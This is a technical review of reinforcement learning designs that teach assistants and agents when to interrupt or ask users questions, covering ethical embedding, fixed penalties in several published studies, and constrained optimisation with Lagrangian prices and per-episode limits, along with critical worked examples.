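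The result also depends on the probabilities estimated from the 500 games. The chosen weight of 0.5 is only about 1.5% above the computed threshold. If the estimates are slightly wrong, the true threshold could be above 0.5, and a less respectful policy would be best. A weight of 1 would have left more room for error while favouring the same policy.

The theorem takes the rewards as given, so it holds even if the respect signal misrepresents respect. If players often hold the paddle still while concentrating, the chatbot will learn to interrupt them at those moments, and this behavior will still meet the theorem's definition of ethical.

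Finally, the agent has to find the best policy. In his doctoral thesis on the method, *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, Rodríguez Soto (2023) restricts the guarantee to tabular learning, in which an agent keeps a separate estimate for each state and action. Larger problems usually require deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. He notes that no deep learning algorithm has been proven to find the best policy.

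### Larger problems and several values

Later versions of the method give up some of this certainty to handle harder problems. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) uses an approximate calculation for settings where several agents learn at once. *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by the same team, uses deep reinforcement learning because the exact method could handle only small problems. The team tested this approach on a scaled-up version of a game in which agents gather resources. A survey chatbot for a complex game would probably need a similar approximation, because its state could include much more than a paddle's position.

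Designers may also want an agent to follow more than one moral value. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to several values that the designer has ranked. The paper's test agent follows safety, comfort and achievement, where achievement is its own task, and it behaves differently depending on their order. If a chatbot had to respect both a player's concentration and their privacy, its designer would have to rank the two for cases where the least disruptive question is also the most intrusive, because the computation can't supply that ranking.

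### What the chatbot learned

Roselló-Marín and colleagues trained the chatbot with Q-learning, a standard tabular method that updates the estimate for the chosen action after every step:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next state)

The learning rate α determines how far each new experience shifts the estimate. Both α and the discount factor γ were 0.7. The chatbot usually took the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tried a random one to keep exploring. Training lasted 1,000 games. For comparison, the researchers trained a second chatbot on the task reward alone.

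A learning rate of 0.7 is high for a player who answers at random, because a single skipped question replaces 70% of the old estimate. When outcomes are random, the standard proofs that Q-learning finds the best policy require the learning rate to shrink as experience accumulates. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used a rate of 0.8 in the garbage game, but they describe that environment as deterministic and say the rate matters little there. The training results are therefore better evidence than the theorem of what the Pong chatbot learned.

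The respectful chatbot took longer to learn than the task-only one. Once trained, it asked far fewer questions during play and asked most of its questions in menus. A larger share of its questions got valid answers. Roselló-Marín and colleagues present these results as learning curves, without giving figures for the final differences.

The respectful chatbot's total reward was negative. The researchers explain that it lost points by not using every quiet moment in slow play. It therefore scored lower on its own respect signal partly because it stayed silent too often while someone was playing, which many players would probably see as a virtue.

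A chatbot with no respect signal is also easy to beat. A fairer baseline would be a fixed rule to ask questions only in the menus after each level. The chatbot's state already shows whether a menu is open, so the rule requires no learning, and the simulated player would give valid answers to more than 80% of its questions. In Pong, this one line of code covers most of the situations that call for ethical behaviour. Roselló-Marín and colleagues argue that agents need to learn such behaviour because designers can't easily identify all of these situations in advance, which may be true of more complicated games.

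### Why respect seemed to cost nothing

In their abstract, Roselló-Marín and colleagues say that the chatbot avoided disturbing the player "while getting even a higher percentage of valid answers" than the unethical one. But the researchers had programmed the simulated player to answer better in menus, so this result doesn't show that a survey loses nothing by respecting the player. After the first level, a question in a menu has an 81% chance of a valid answer, compared with 50% for a question during that level. Any chatbot that moves its questions from play to menus will get a higher percentage of valid answers from this player, whatever its reason for moving them.

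Real players may well prefer questions in menus. In Bailey and Konstan's experiment, people found interruptions between tasks less annoying than interruptions in the middle of one. But less annoyed players won't necessarily answer more questions. Suppose a player answers 90% of questions during play, just to get them off the screen, and only 60% in menus, because they are eager to start the next level. If the chatbot asks each of its 12 questions once, it can expect 10.8 valid answers during play and 7.2 in menus. At a weight of 0.5, the average reward for asking the absorbed player a question is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the chatbot still does better by waiting. With this player, the same respect signal would reduce the expected number of valid answers by 3.6.

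The percentage of valid answers also differs from the task reward, which counts valid answers. A chatbot that gets four valid answers from five questions scores 80%, while one that gets seven from twelve scores 58% but collects more data. Roselló-Marín and colleagues write that the respectful chatbot got more valid answers, but the curve they cite shows the percentage.

The paper's threshold implies that the chatbot gave up some task reward to be more respectful. The most respectful policy was best only when the weight on respect exceeded 0.49237. If it had also earned the most task reward, it would have been best at any positive weight, so the runner-up must have a higher task value. Moving from the runner-up to the most respectful policy loses about half a valid answer for each point of respect gained, or nearly one for each penalty avoided.

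Some of that loss in task value may be only delay, because the task value is discounted. Suppose the chatbot can ask a question now, during the first level, or hold it for a menu ten steps away. Asking now is worth 0.50. With γ = 0.7, waiting is worth 0.81 × 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.02, so a chatbot trained only on the task asks immediately. With γ = 0.99, waiting is worth about 0.73, so the same chatbot would do better to wait. A longer horizon would also give more weight to later questions, which favours waiting because a skipped question is lost for good and the player skips 30% of questions during play but only 5% in later menus. With this player, a longer horizon might have produced much of the respectful behaviour without any respect signal, so the difference between the two chatbots partly reflects the task-only chatbot's short horizon.

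The team published an extended article, *A Conversational Agent that Learns to be Aligned with the Moral Value of Respect* (Roselló Marín, Rodríguez Santiago and colleagues, 2025), in the journal *AI Communications*. Its abstract describes tests comparing the ethical and unethical chatbots in a simple video game and doesn't mention human players. It also makes a more modest claim, that the respectful chatbot avoids disturbing the player while still gathering as much information as possible, without mentioning a higher percentage of valid answers. A trial with people would need to measure their annoyance as well as their answers.

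## Fixed penalties for unwanted prompts and wasted questions

Ethical embedding computes the weight on respect from a model of the whole problem. Most designers instead set a fixed penalty by hand for each kind of annoyance, such as 5 points for a notification that the user swipes away.

Under Horvitz's rule, the penalty for an unwelcome prompt determines how sure the agent should be that a prompt is welcome before it speaks. If a welcome prompt earns 1 point, an unwelcome one loses *c* points, and silence earns nothing, the agent should prompt when the chance of a welcome exceeds *c* / (1 + *c*). This threshold is 9% for a penalty of 0.1, 50% for a penalty of 1, and 83% for a penalty of 5. A designer who picks a penalty because it feels severe enough is also picking this threshold, often without calculating it.

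### When being ignored is cheap

*Quick Question* (Ho, Balaji and colleagues, 2020), an early field test, shows the effect a low penalty can have. The study put an app on the phones of 30 people, nearly all students, for five weeks. Between 10am and 10pm, the app sent them questions that take a few seconds to answer, such as how long ago they last drank water, how noisy their surroundings were, or what 23 × 33 is. Every minute, the phone reported the time, the user's location and movement, the screen and ringer settings, and the minutes since the last notification to a server, which decided whether to send a question.

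For half the participants, a reinforcement learning agent made that decision, with a separate agent learning from scratch for each person. For the other half, the server sent questions at random times for three weeks, then trained a classifier on which ones people answered and let the classifier decide for the last two weeks. This second approach, supervised learning, predicts the response to each prompt separately and ignores how one prompt affects the next.

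The learning agent earned up to 1 point for an answer, lost 5 points if the user dismissed the notification, and lost 0.1 if the user ignored it. Ho and colleagues describe the answer reward as decaying exponentially with response time, to encourage prompts that get an immediate reply. The printed formula, *t*⁰·⁹ for a response time *t*, instead increases with response time, so it is probably a misprint for something like 0.9ᵗ.

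In all, the app sent 66,300 notifications. People answered 31.5% of them, dismissed 3.0% and ignored 65.5%. The table gives weekly averages per person.

| | Answered | Dismissed | Share answered | Share dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, week 1 | 214.9 | 11.8 | 42% | 3% |
| Learning agent, week 3 | 138.6 | 22.3 | 22% | 6% |
| Learning agent, week 5 | 112.2 | 8.1 | 20% | 2% |
| Learning agent, all five weeks | 153.6 | 15.3 | 27% | 3% |
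| Random timing, weeks 1 to 3 | 108.5 | 10.2 | 48% | 5% |
| Trained classifier, weeks 4 and 5 | 164.6 | 21.9 | 34% | 6% |

The heavy penalty for dismissals seems to have worked. With it, dismissals peaked at 25.4 per person in the second week and fell to 8.1 by the fifth, while with the classifier they rose to 24.6. The classifier was not trained to avoid dismissals in particular, because its training data gave dismissed and ignored prompts the same label.

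The light penalty for ignored prompts had the opposite effect. Dividing the number of answers by the share of prompts answered suggests that the learning agent sent each person about 570 prompts a week, or 81 a day, compared with about 480 a week for the trained classifier. The agent lost 40 points for the roughly 400 prompts that each person ignored, as much as it would lose for eight dismissals. If a user never dismisses anything, the threshold is the 9% calculated above, so the agent should keep prompting someone who ignores nine prompts out of ten. A penalty of 0.5 would have raised the threshold to 33%, well above the 20% of prompts that people were answering by the fifth week.

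The app's design made the problem worse. Each new question replaced the old one, so the agent could swap an unanswered prompt for a new one for a penalty of only 0.1. Ho and colleagues concluded that they had not penalized ignored notifications enough.

Participants' opinions were mixed. On a five-point scale, they rated the learning agent's timing 3.6 in the first two weeks and 4.0 in the last, while ratings for the other system stayed at about 4.0. When a prompt asked whether they were available, 73% of the learning agent's users who answered said yes, against 54% in the other group, but neither figure includes people who were too busy to answer. In the final survey, six of the learning agent's 14 respondents complained that prompts came far too often. They had been told to expect up to 150 a day and earned $50 a week for taking part, so ordinary users would probably have been less patient.

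An answer could also be worthless. One participant found the arithmetic questions too hard and picked answers at random instead of dismissing them. The agent earned the same reward for these random answers as for any other answer.

### Charging for the effort a question takes

Language models that work with people can also waste their users' time with questions. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) scored each conversation by its task result, minus a penalty proportional to the number of tokens (word fragments) the user read and wrote, plus an interactivity score from 0 to 1 given by another language model. To judge a single reply, they simulated the next few turns, so a good question was rewarded for the better answer it led to later.

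The best trained version solved 16.5% of difficult mathematics problems with a simulated user, using 2,370 tokens per conversation. The same underlying model, when only instructed to ask questions, solved 12.5% and used 2,900 tokens. In a study of 201 online workers who wrote documents with an assistant's help, the trained model cut their time by 10.4% and raised their satisfaction by 17.6%. However, a token count is a crude measure of the burden on the user because it doesn't reflect how hard a question is to answer.

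*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) penalizes questions according to the effort they take to answer. Its training method is called PPP, for productivity, proactivity and personalization, and runs in a simulated environment called UserVille. A language model first rewrites a detailed bug report, 194 words long on average, as a vague one of about 11 words. The coding agent receives the vague version and has to find the functions that need changing. It can search the code or question a simulated user, a second language model that has the full report. The simulated user sorts each question by how much effort it takes to answer.

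| Effort | What answering involves | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The answer is in the full report | +0.05 per session, if every question is low-effort |
| Medium | The user thinks about it but doesn't know | −0.1 per question |
| High | The user would have to do extra work, such as inspecting the code | −0.5 per question |

The agent also gains or loses points depending on whether it follows the simulated user's stated preference. One user wants questions only at the start, another answers only multiple-choice questions, and another wants no questions at all. Sun and colleagues trained the agent on 12 such preferences and tested it on those and eight new ones.

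They trained the same model with different combinations of rewards to see what each reward contributed. The scores below are for 488 vague bug reports, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training rewards | Finding the right functions | Low-effort sessions | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 |
| Task only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 57.43 |
| Task and preferences | 53.35 | 37.75 | 94.21 |
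| Task and effort | 55.48 | 87.15 | 47.25 |
| All three | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 |

Compared with training on the task alone, the full set of rewards lowered task performance by half a point and raised the share of low-effort sessions by 33 points. On a separate test of web research, the fully trained agent also did slightly better at the task, scoring 26.63 against 25.45. Training may have made the agent worse at repairing code from the original detailed reports. Its success rate there was about 53%, down from 55.8% before training, though the difference could be due to chance.

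Sun and colleagues argue that an agent with no penalty for effort sends many poor questions instead of addressing what is blocking it, and that this can hurt its task performance. Dropping the effort reward lowered the task score from 56.26 to 53.35. But the agent trained on the task alone had the highest task score, so the evidence that penalizing effort improves task performance is mixed.

The two respect signals also conflict. Without the preference rewards, low-effort sessions rose from 75.55 to 87.15. One reason may be that some simulated users prefer at least three questions, which gives the agent more chances to ask a bad one.

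In preliminary experiments, Sun and colleagues varied the penalties and the bonus. With neither, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session, of which 2.39 were good. With penalties alone, it asked 0.81, of which 0.72 were good. The penalties removed about 2.2 bad questions per session, but also 1.7 good ones. An agent can't be certain in advance how hard a question will be to answer, so a penalty for bad questions makes every question riskier. Adding the small bonus raised the total to 1.10, of which 1.02 were good.

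### Penalties that vanish when the task fails

A detail of the training formula weakens these prices. The agent attempts each task eight times, and training makes the behaviour in better-than-average attempts more likely. This technique, called group relative policy optimization, needs an "advantage" for each attempt, which Sun and colleagues define as

advantage = (clip(*R*, 0, 1) − mean of *R*) / standard deviation of *R*

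*R* is the attempt's total reward. Clipping replaces any total below 0 with 0 and any total above 1 with 1. The table shows the effect on six possible attempts, leaving out the preference rewards and assuming that a solved task earns 1.

| Attempt | Task | Effort | Total | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, one low-effort question | 1 | +0.05 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Solved, one medium-effort question | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
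| Solved, three high-effort questions | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Failed, one low-effort question | 0 | +0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Failed, one medium-effort question | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Failed, three high-effort questions | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

When the task fails, the agent gets the same score for one medium-effort question as for three high-effort ones. Suppose four attempts fail with totals of 0, 0, −0.5 and −1.5. The mean is −0.5 and all four clipped rewards are 0, so all four attempts have the same positive advantage. Taken literally, the formula would reinforce the attempt with the worst questions as strongly as the attempts with none. If the code instead clips the rewards before averaging them, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from these attempts.

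Clipping also removes the 0.05 bonus for easy questions when the agent solves the task without penalties, because the reward is already at its maximum. The bonus can matter only when the agent fails, gets partial credit, or has lost points for something else.

The agent still learned to ask better questions, presumably because penalties count in full on most successful attempts and the habits it learns there carry over to other attempts. During training, medium-effort questions became more common and then rarer, while high-effort questions stayed rare. But the penalties don't protect the users who most need protection, those who answer several hard questions and still get a wrong fix.

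Other scoring rules share this gap. Wu and colleagues cap their length penalty at 1, so once a conversation reaches the cap, further words cost nothing. *Ask When It Pays* (2026) evaluates agents that have to find a particular object and can ask questions on the way. It gives each type of question a fixed weight, charges for every repeat, and multiplies the score for a success by

exp(−(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + w₄n₄))

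where each *n* is the number of questions of one type and each *w* is its weight. A failure scores zero however many questions the agent asked. The measure therefore can't distinguish an agent that fails after one question from an agent that fails after twenty.

Removing the floor would fix this, but the agent might then stop asking questions before it has learned to ask well. Agents fail often early in training, and every failure with questions would score worse than a failure without them. A smaller penalty that still applies after a failure would be a compromise.

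### The test with real programmers

Sun and colleagues also recruited 33 people with programming experience, who worked on real bugs with three coding agents in 300 sessions. The participants could see the full bug report and a correct fix, so they could look up answers that an ordinary user might not have.

| | Untrained model | PPP-trained model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 3.45 | 3.75 | 3.79 |
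| Problems solved | 70% | 71% | 85% |

The PPP-trained model solved barely more problems than the model it started from, so its higher rating probably came from how it dealt with people. It asked at least one question in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other models. In 79% of its sessions, participants said the number of questions was about right. They more often thought the other two models asked too few.

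However, participants reported more high-effort and low-effort questions from the trained model than from the others. The agent had learned to avoid questions that a simulated user defined as high-effort, and Sun and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the gap between simulated and real effort. Some participants complained that the questions were generic or excessive, and that the agent kept repeating itself when they couldn't supply a detail.

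Measured effort can vary with the language model that simulates the user. When Sun and colleagues tested the same trained agent with other language models in the user's role, the share of low-effort sessions ranged from 75% to 89%. A penalty of 0.5 for a high-effort question means little if different models classify different questions as high-effort.

### What a penalty for wrong interruptions prevents

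*Pulse* (Zhuang, Liang and Ren, 2026) tests a single fixed penalty more cleanly. It pairs an agent that carries out long tasks, such as booking travel, with a second agent that stores the user's preferences and monitors the first. The memory agent can stay silent, pass on a note without stopping anything, or interrupt by blocking an action before it takes effect. It earns 1 point for the right choice and 0 for most wrong ones, but loses 1 point for an unnecessary interruption.

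In one example, the user had asked for meeting notes in the Obsidian app, but the memory agent had information that this user mostly used Notion. The agent would have lost a point for pausing to ask which app to use, because the request had already specified Obsidian.

Zhuang and colleagues compared this penalty with a version in which a wrong interruption earned 0, like any other mistake. The counts of justified and wrong interruptions below follow from the totals and success rates they report. The last two columns give the share of checkpoints completed on a set of professional workflow tasks and a set of personal app tasks.

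| Memory agent | Interruptions | Justified | Wrong | Workflows | Personal apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 494 | 371 | 123 | 66.5% | 41.1% |
| Trained, no penalty | 557 | 381 | 176 | 69.2% | 43.8% |
| Trained, penalty of 1 | 346 | 281 | 65 | 71.9% | 46.4% |

Without a penalty, training made the agent interrupt more often, and the share of justified interruptions fell from 75.1% to 68.4%. With the penalty, that share rose to 81.2%. A shift in this direction is expected because the penalty raises how sure the agent must be before interrupting. If silence is right whenever an interruption is wrong, the agent should interrupt when it is more than 50% sure it needs to, and a penalty of 1 raises that threshold to 67%.

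The penalty prevented 111 wrong interruptions but also 100 justified ones. Task scores still rose. A wrong interruption wastes effort by making the working agent plan again, and the memory agent may have delivered some of its warnings as notes instead. Zhuang and colleagues also report that the fully trained system took 204 seconds per workflow task, down from 234 before training.

In this experiment, respect and task performance improved together, but the agent was interrupting another program. A mistaken interruption makes a person lose concentration as well as time, so the right penalty for interrupting people could be higher. With a higher penalty, the agent would also miss more real conflicts, and task scores might start to fall.

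### Charging for silence too

If an agent is penalized only for speaking, its silence carries no penalty. But silence can also burden the user, as it did with the household robot that asked nothing. Some designers therefore also penalize an agent for guessing when it should have asked.

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained models to answer questions about financial tables. Some of the questions leave out a necessary detail. For example, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" has two answers if the table covers two years. Besides the reward for a correct answer, the model gains or loses 0.3 points depending on whether it asked for clarification.

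| | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| The question is ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| The question is clear | −0.3 | 0 |

If the chance that a question is ambiguous is *p*, the expected reward is 0.3*p* − 0.3(1 − *p*) for asking and −0.3*p* for answering directly. Based only on these rewards and penalties, the model should ask whenever *p* is above one third. The threshold would be one half if correctly answering a clear question also earned 0.3, but Li and colleagues deliberately gave no such bonus, which favours asking.

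With these penalties, the model asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous questions and 26.0% of clear ones. Without them, the shares fell to 17.1% and 3.6%, and the accuracy score fell from 0.795 to 0.736. Only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so most of the requests made with the penalties would concern clear questions. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask for clarification about 358 times with the penalties, including 218 times on clear questions, and about 58 times without them. The gain in accuracy therefore comes with about 300 more requests per 1,000 questions, most of them needless.

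The rewards and penalties in *When and What to Ask* (2026) encourage asking more strongly. Its models work over several turns on requests with missing information. A model loses 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for a question that misses every gap, so a pointless question scores 1.2 points better than a premature answer. A question that addresses at least one gap gains between 0.8 and 1 point. The model also loses 2 points if it is still asking on the last turn. This scoring suits a training set in which every request lacks information, but a model trained only on such requests could easily pester a user whose request was complete.

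*IntentRL* (2026) trains agents to find out what a user wants before starting a long research task. It penalizes questions that repeat earlier ones, stray from the subject, or only restate the request. The penalty for repetition grows with the number of redundant questions already in the conversation.

### Rewarding a window instead of a moment

There is often more than one right moment for an assistant to act unasked. In *ProActor*, Ding, He and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant that follows conversations between a company's staff and its customers and decides when to trigger actions in the company's software. A language model read each complete conversation and marked the turns at which each action would have been appropriate. The assistant could earn credit for acting at any of those turns.

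One of the rewards they tried was

reward = match + 0.05 × timing − 0.01 × false triggers

"Match" measures how well the proposed actions agree with the marked ones. "Timing" is the share of proposed actions that come before their window closes. "False triggers" is the share of triggered actions that fall outside what the annotations allow. An action proposed long before its window opens still gets full credit for timing, so the main restraint on acting too early is the false-trigger penalty, which is at most 0.01 at these weights.

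The same fixed penalties made the assistant prompt users more readily in customer support and less readily in mortgage consultations. In customer support, this reward raised the timing score by 3% but multiplied the false-trigger rate by 2.5, to 7.0%. In mortgage consultations, it cut false triggers by 43%, but the timing score fell by 42%.

Ding and colleagues also increased the penalty for false triggers in stages, to let the assistant explore before making it cautious. The penalty's weight was zero in the first third of training, 0.1 in the second, and 0.4 in the last. In customer support, the false-trigger rate still rose to 11.4%, more than three times its level before training.

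Ding and colleagues preferred a reward that mixed the match score with a language model's judgment of timing against written criteria. That judgment's share of the reward grew to 30% during training. In customer support, this raised the timing score by 44%, but false triggers nearly tripled, to 10.9%. In the mortgage data, the timing score doubled and false triggers rose by a factor of 2.5, to 1.3%. They consider this the best balance because their overall ranking combines timing with accuracy. Whether it is a good balance for the staff depends on how false triggers affect them. For actions that can't be undone, Ding and colleagues recommend asking the user for consent first, which would turn each false trigger into another interruption.

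### Adjusting the price to the user

A penalty fixed before training suits an average user at best. One remedy is to let the penalty vary. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains an assistant under many different penalties for asking questions and includes the current penalty in its input. The same assistant can then ask fewer questions when the penalty is higher, without retraining, but someone still has to choose the penalty.

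Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) designed Coco, the desktop assistant in *Deep Personalization*, to watch the screen and offer help unasked. Coco tries to learn each user's tolerance for these offers from their reactions. It treats its decision to speak as correct if the user accepts the offer, and as a mistake to revise if the user rejects it. It then uses the corrected examples to rewrite its instructions or adjust the underlying model.

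If such a system learned only from rejections, it would tend to go silent and get no more reactions to learn from. Coco therefore also searches its records for moments when it said nothing and the user then repeated the same operation, got stuck, or asked an AI for help, and counts these as missed opportunities. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these are only possible opportunities, since someone who is stuck may still want to be left alone.

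Coco can learn quite specific lessons. On one author's computer, it had learned by the second day that a visible "TODO" often meant a chance to help. By the fifth day, it had learned to help when the author was filling in a "TODO" and not to interrupt when they were reading through the whole document.

On a benchmark with simulated users, this adaptation increased the share of moments when help was wanted that one model detected from 17% to 49%, but it also raised the model's false-alarm rate from 5% to 25%. Before the adaptation, the model had rarely offered help.

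Ten people then used Coco for a week in their everyday work. Shao and colleagues counted accepted suggestions, rejected suggestions, and requests for help that users made while Coco was silent. They combined the counts in a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × accepted / (2 × accepted + rejected + requests)

The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. On the first day, six of the ten participants had a score of zero because Coco had made no suggestion they found helpful. All six later received suggestions they found helpful. All ten participants used the adapting version, so the trial can't separate the effect of Coco's learning from the effect of users getting used to Coco.

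F1 also applies a fixed penalty, because it treats a rejected suggestion and an unprompted request as equally bad. Suppose that on Monday a user accepts one suggestion, rejects two and makes six unprompted requests, for an F1 score of 0.20. On Friday the user accepts five suggestions, rejects six and makes three unprompted requests, for a score of 0.53. The score more than doubles even though unwanted interruptions rise from two to six.

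## Limits on violations: on average or in every episode

With a fixed penalty, the designer chooses the price of an interruption and finds out afterwards how many interruptions that price allows. A constrained decision process reverses this. The designer states how much disturbance is acceptable, and training finds the price. The agent should

maximize E[task reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

The cost is the amount of disturbance in one episode, *d* is the limit, and E is the average over episodes. For the survey agent, which can send three to sixteen prompts a day, the limit might be two ignored prompts a day. Users can judge whether that is acceptable more easily than whether a weight of 0.3 is. Rescaling the task reward also doesn't change what the limit means, whereas a fixed penalty would have to change too.

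### A price that adjusts itself

The usual way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit back into a penalty. The agent maximizes

task reward − λ × (cost − d)

where λ is the current price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps, as *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The agent improves its policy at the current price, and then the price changes:

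new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

λ rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls, though never below zero, when the agent stays under it. The step size η sets how fast λ changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls λ a "learned price of constraint violation".

This example uses the survey agent's five policies, with a limit of 2 ignored prompts a day, a step size of 0.02 and a starting penalty of 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, it assumes the agent immediately finds the best policy for each new penalty.

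| Round | Price λ | Best policy | Ignored per day | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16 prompts | 10 | 0 + 0.02 × (10 − 2) = 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 16 prompts | 10 | 0.16 + 0.02 × (10 − 2) = 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 5 prompts, in breaks | 1 | 0.32 + 0.02 × (1 − 2) = 0.30 |

The penalty per ignored prompt then falls by 0.02 a round. Five prompts remain the best policy until the penalty drops below 2/9 (about 0.222). In round 8 it reaches 0.22, the agent goes back to sixteen prompts, and the penalty rises to 0.38. The agent then repeats a cycle of eight rounds with five prompts and one round with sixteen. It averages (8 × 1 + 10) / 9 = 2 ignored prompts a day, which is exactly the limit.

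None of the policies in the cycle has a cost of 2, so the agent meets the limit only by switching between them. If the designer stops training in one of the sixteen-prompt rounds and releases that round's policy, users will ignore ten prompts every day.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same thing happens in a simple monitoring task. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two areas, and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the areas, and from an area it can either stay or return to the base. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

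The agent won't learn to do this with any fixed weights. Suppose each step at the base earns 1 point, and each area has its own weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there. If one area's weight is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent goes to that area and never leaves. If both weights are exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward, so the agent has no reason to choose one over another.

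Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep updating the penalty weights after training, and train a policy that takes the current weights as an input. Each weight records how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement. They prove that, under fairly standard assumptions, the agent's long-run averages meet every limit with probability one, and its average reward comes close to the best possible, and closer still with a smaller step size. The guarantee covers only long-run averages, and the agent breaks the limit for stretches at a time to meet it overall.

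With less ideal learners, the swings can be larger. According to the textbook, if the Lagrange multiplier adjusts too slowly, the agent keeps violating the limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this instability "a broadly recognized challenge". One remedy adjusts the multiplier based on the current violation and how fast it is changing, in addition to the accumulated total. In a simulator the swings only waste computing time, but an agent that learns from real users would send them extra prompts on every upswing in violations.

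### What an average can hide

Because λ is a weight, the Lagrangian method can select only policies that maximize a weighted sum of task reward and respect. Suppose a chatbot has three policies, with these task reward and respect values per session: A (10, 0), B (4, 4) and C (0, 10). Like the survey agent's twelve-prompt policy, B lies in a dent in the frontier, so no weight makes it the best. Ethical embedding, which gave the survey chatbot its linear weight, would choose C, which earns no task reward.

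Suppose the designer requires an average respect of at least 4. The best solution is to play A in 60% of sessions and C in the other 40%, for an average task reward of 6 and an average respect of 4. B also meets the requirement, but its task reward is only 4. The mixture is therefore better by the designer's criterion, even though respect is zero in most sessions.

The result changes if the designer applies the requirement to each session instead of to the averages. Suppose an outcome is worth its task reward if respect is at least 4, and nothing otherwise. The designer can average task reward and respect across sessions and then apply this rule, a criterion known as scalarized expected returns. Alternatively, the designer can apply the rule to each session and then average the values, a criterion known as expected scalarized returns.

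| Policy | Average task reward | Average respect | Rule applied to the averages | Rule applied to each session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Always C | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A in 60%, C in 40% | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The mixture is the best policy if the requirement applies on average, but worthless if it applies in every session, because its A sessions fail the requirement and its C sessions get nothing done. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, point out that the two criteria always agree when the rule is a plain weighted sum. They can differ only if the value of a result depends on something like a threshold.

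A single policy's average cost can also hide bad sessions. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has four times the permitted cost. They therefore also report the average over the worst 10% of episodes, which is 100 here. This is a form of conditional value at risk, a measure from finance.

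A limit on the average can hide bad cases even more easily when good behaviour earns a negative score. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in language models trained to keep their average harmfulness score below zero. If one response scores −10 and another scores 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second response is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation. They prevent it by counting every negative score as zero, so the average can be zero only if no response is unsafe.

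They compared this method with one that limits the average. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the share of safe responses rose from 44% to 91% with the average limit and to 96% with their method. Only their method also made the model more helpful. The scoring model that supplied the training costs also produced these percentages, which may make both methods look better than they are. When GPT-4 judged responses to mostly different prompts, the shares were 51% with the average limit and 72% with their method. A designer who combines courtesy and disturbance in one score should expect the same problem, because a friendly greeting could then offset a notification in the middle of the night.

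### Four ways to train restraint in Craftax

In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) tested whether training on each episode's result gives a different agent from training on averages. They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, builds tools and fights monsters, and added three moral rules, each forbidding something that raises the score.

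- No Killing forbids killing harmless creatures such as cows, which are easy food. The agent can grow plants to eat instead.
- Sustainability forbids harvesting more than eight units of wood in an episode.
- Proportional Force forbids killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away.

They trained agents in four ways. One group lost 10 points for each violation, and in some versions the episode also ended after the first violation or the fourth. Another group maximized a weighted sum of game score and violations, with five different weights. A third used the Lagrangian method, with limits between 0.5 and 4 violations per episode on average. The last group maximized a utility that Singh and colleagues calculated from each episode's totals:

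utility = σ(12 × (k + 0.5 − v)) × score − c × v

Here *v* is the number of violations in the episode, *k* is the number allowed, and *c* is a small penalty for each violation. The function σ is close to 1 while the agent is within its limit and close to 0 once it has exceeded it. With one violation allowed, a penalty of 1 and a score of 35, the utility is 35 with no violations, 33.9 with one, and −1.9 with two. A kill is worth about 2.5 points in No Killing, so the agent gains from the one kill it is allowed, but with a second it would lose nearly everything it has earned in the episode.

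To train on this utility, Singh and colleagues rewarded the agent at each step with the change in utility since the previous step. They also added the running totals of score and violations to the agent's observations, because without a count of the creatures it has killed, the agent can't determine whether killing one more would exceed the limit.

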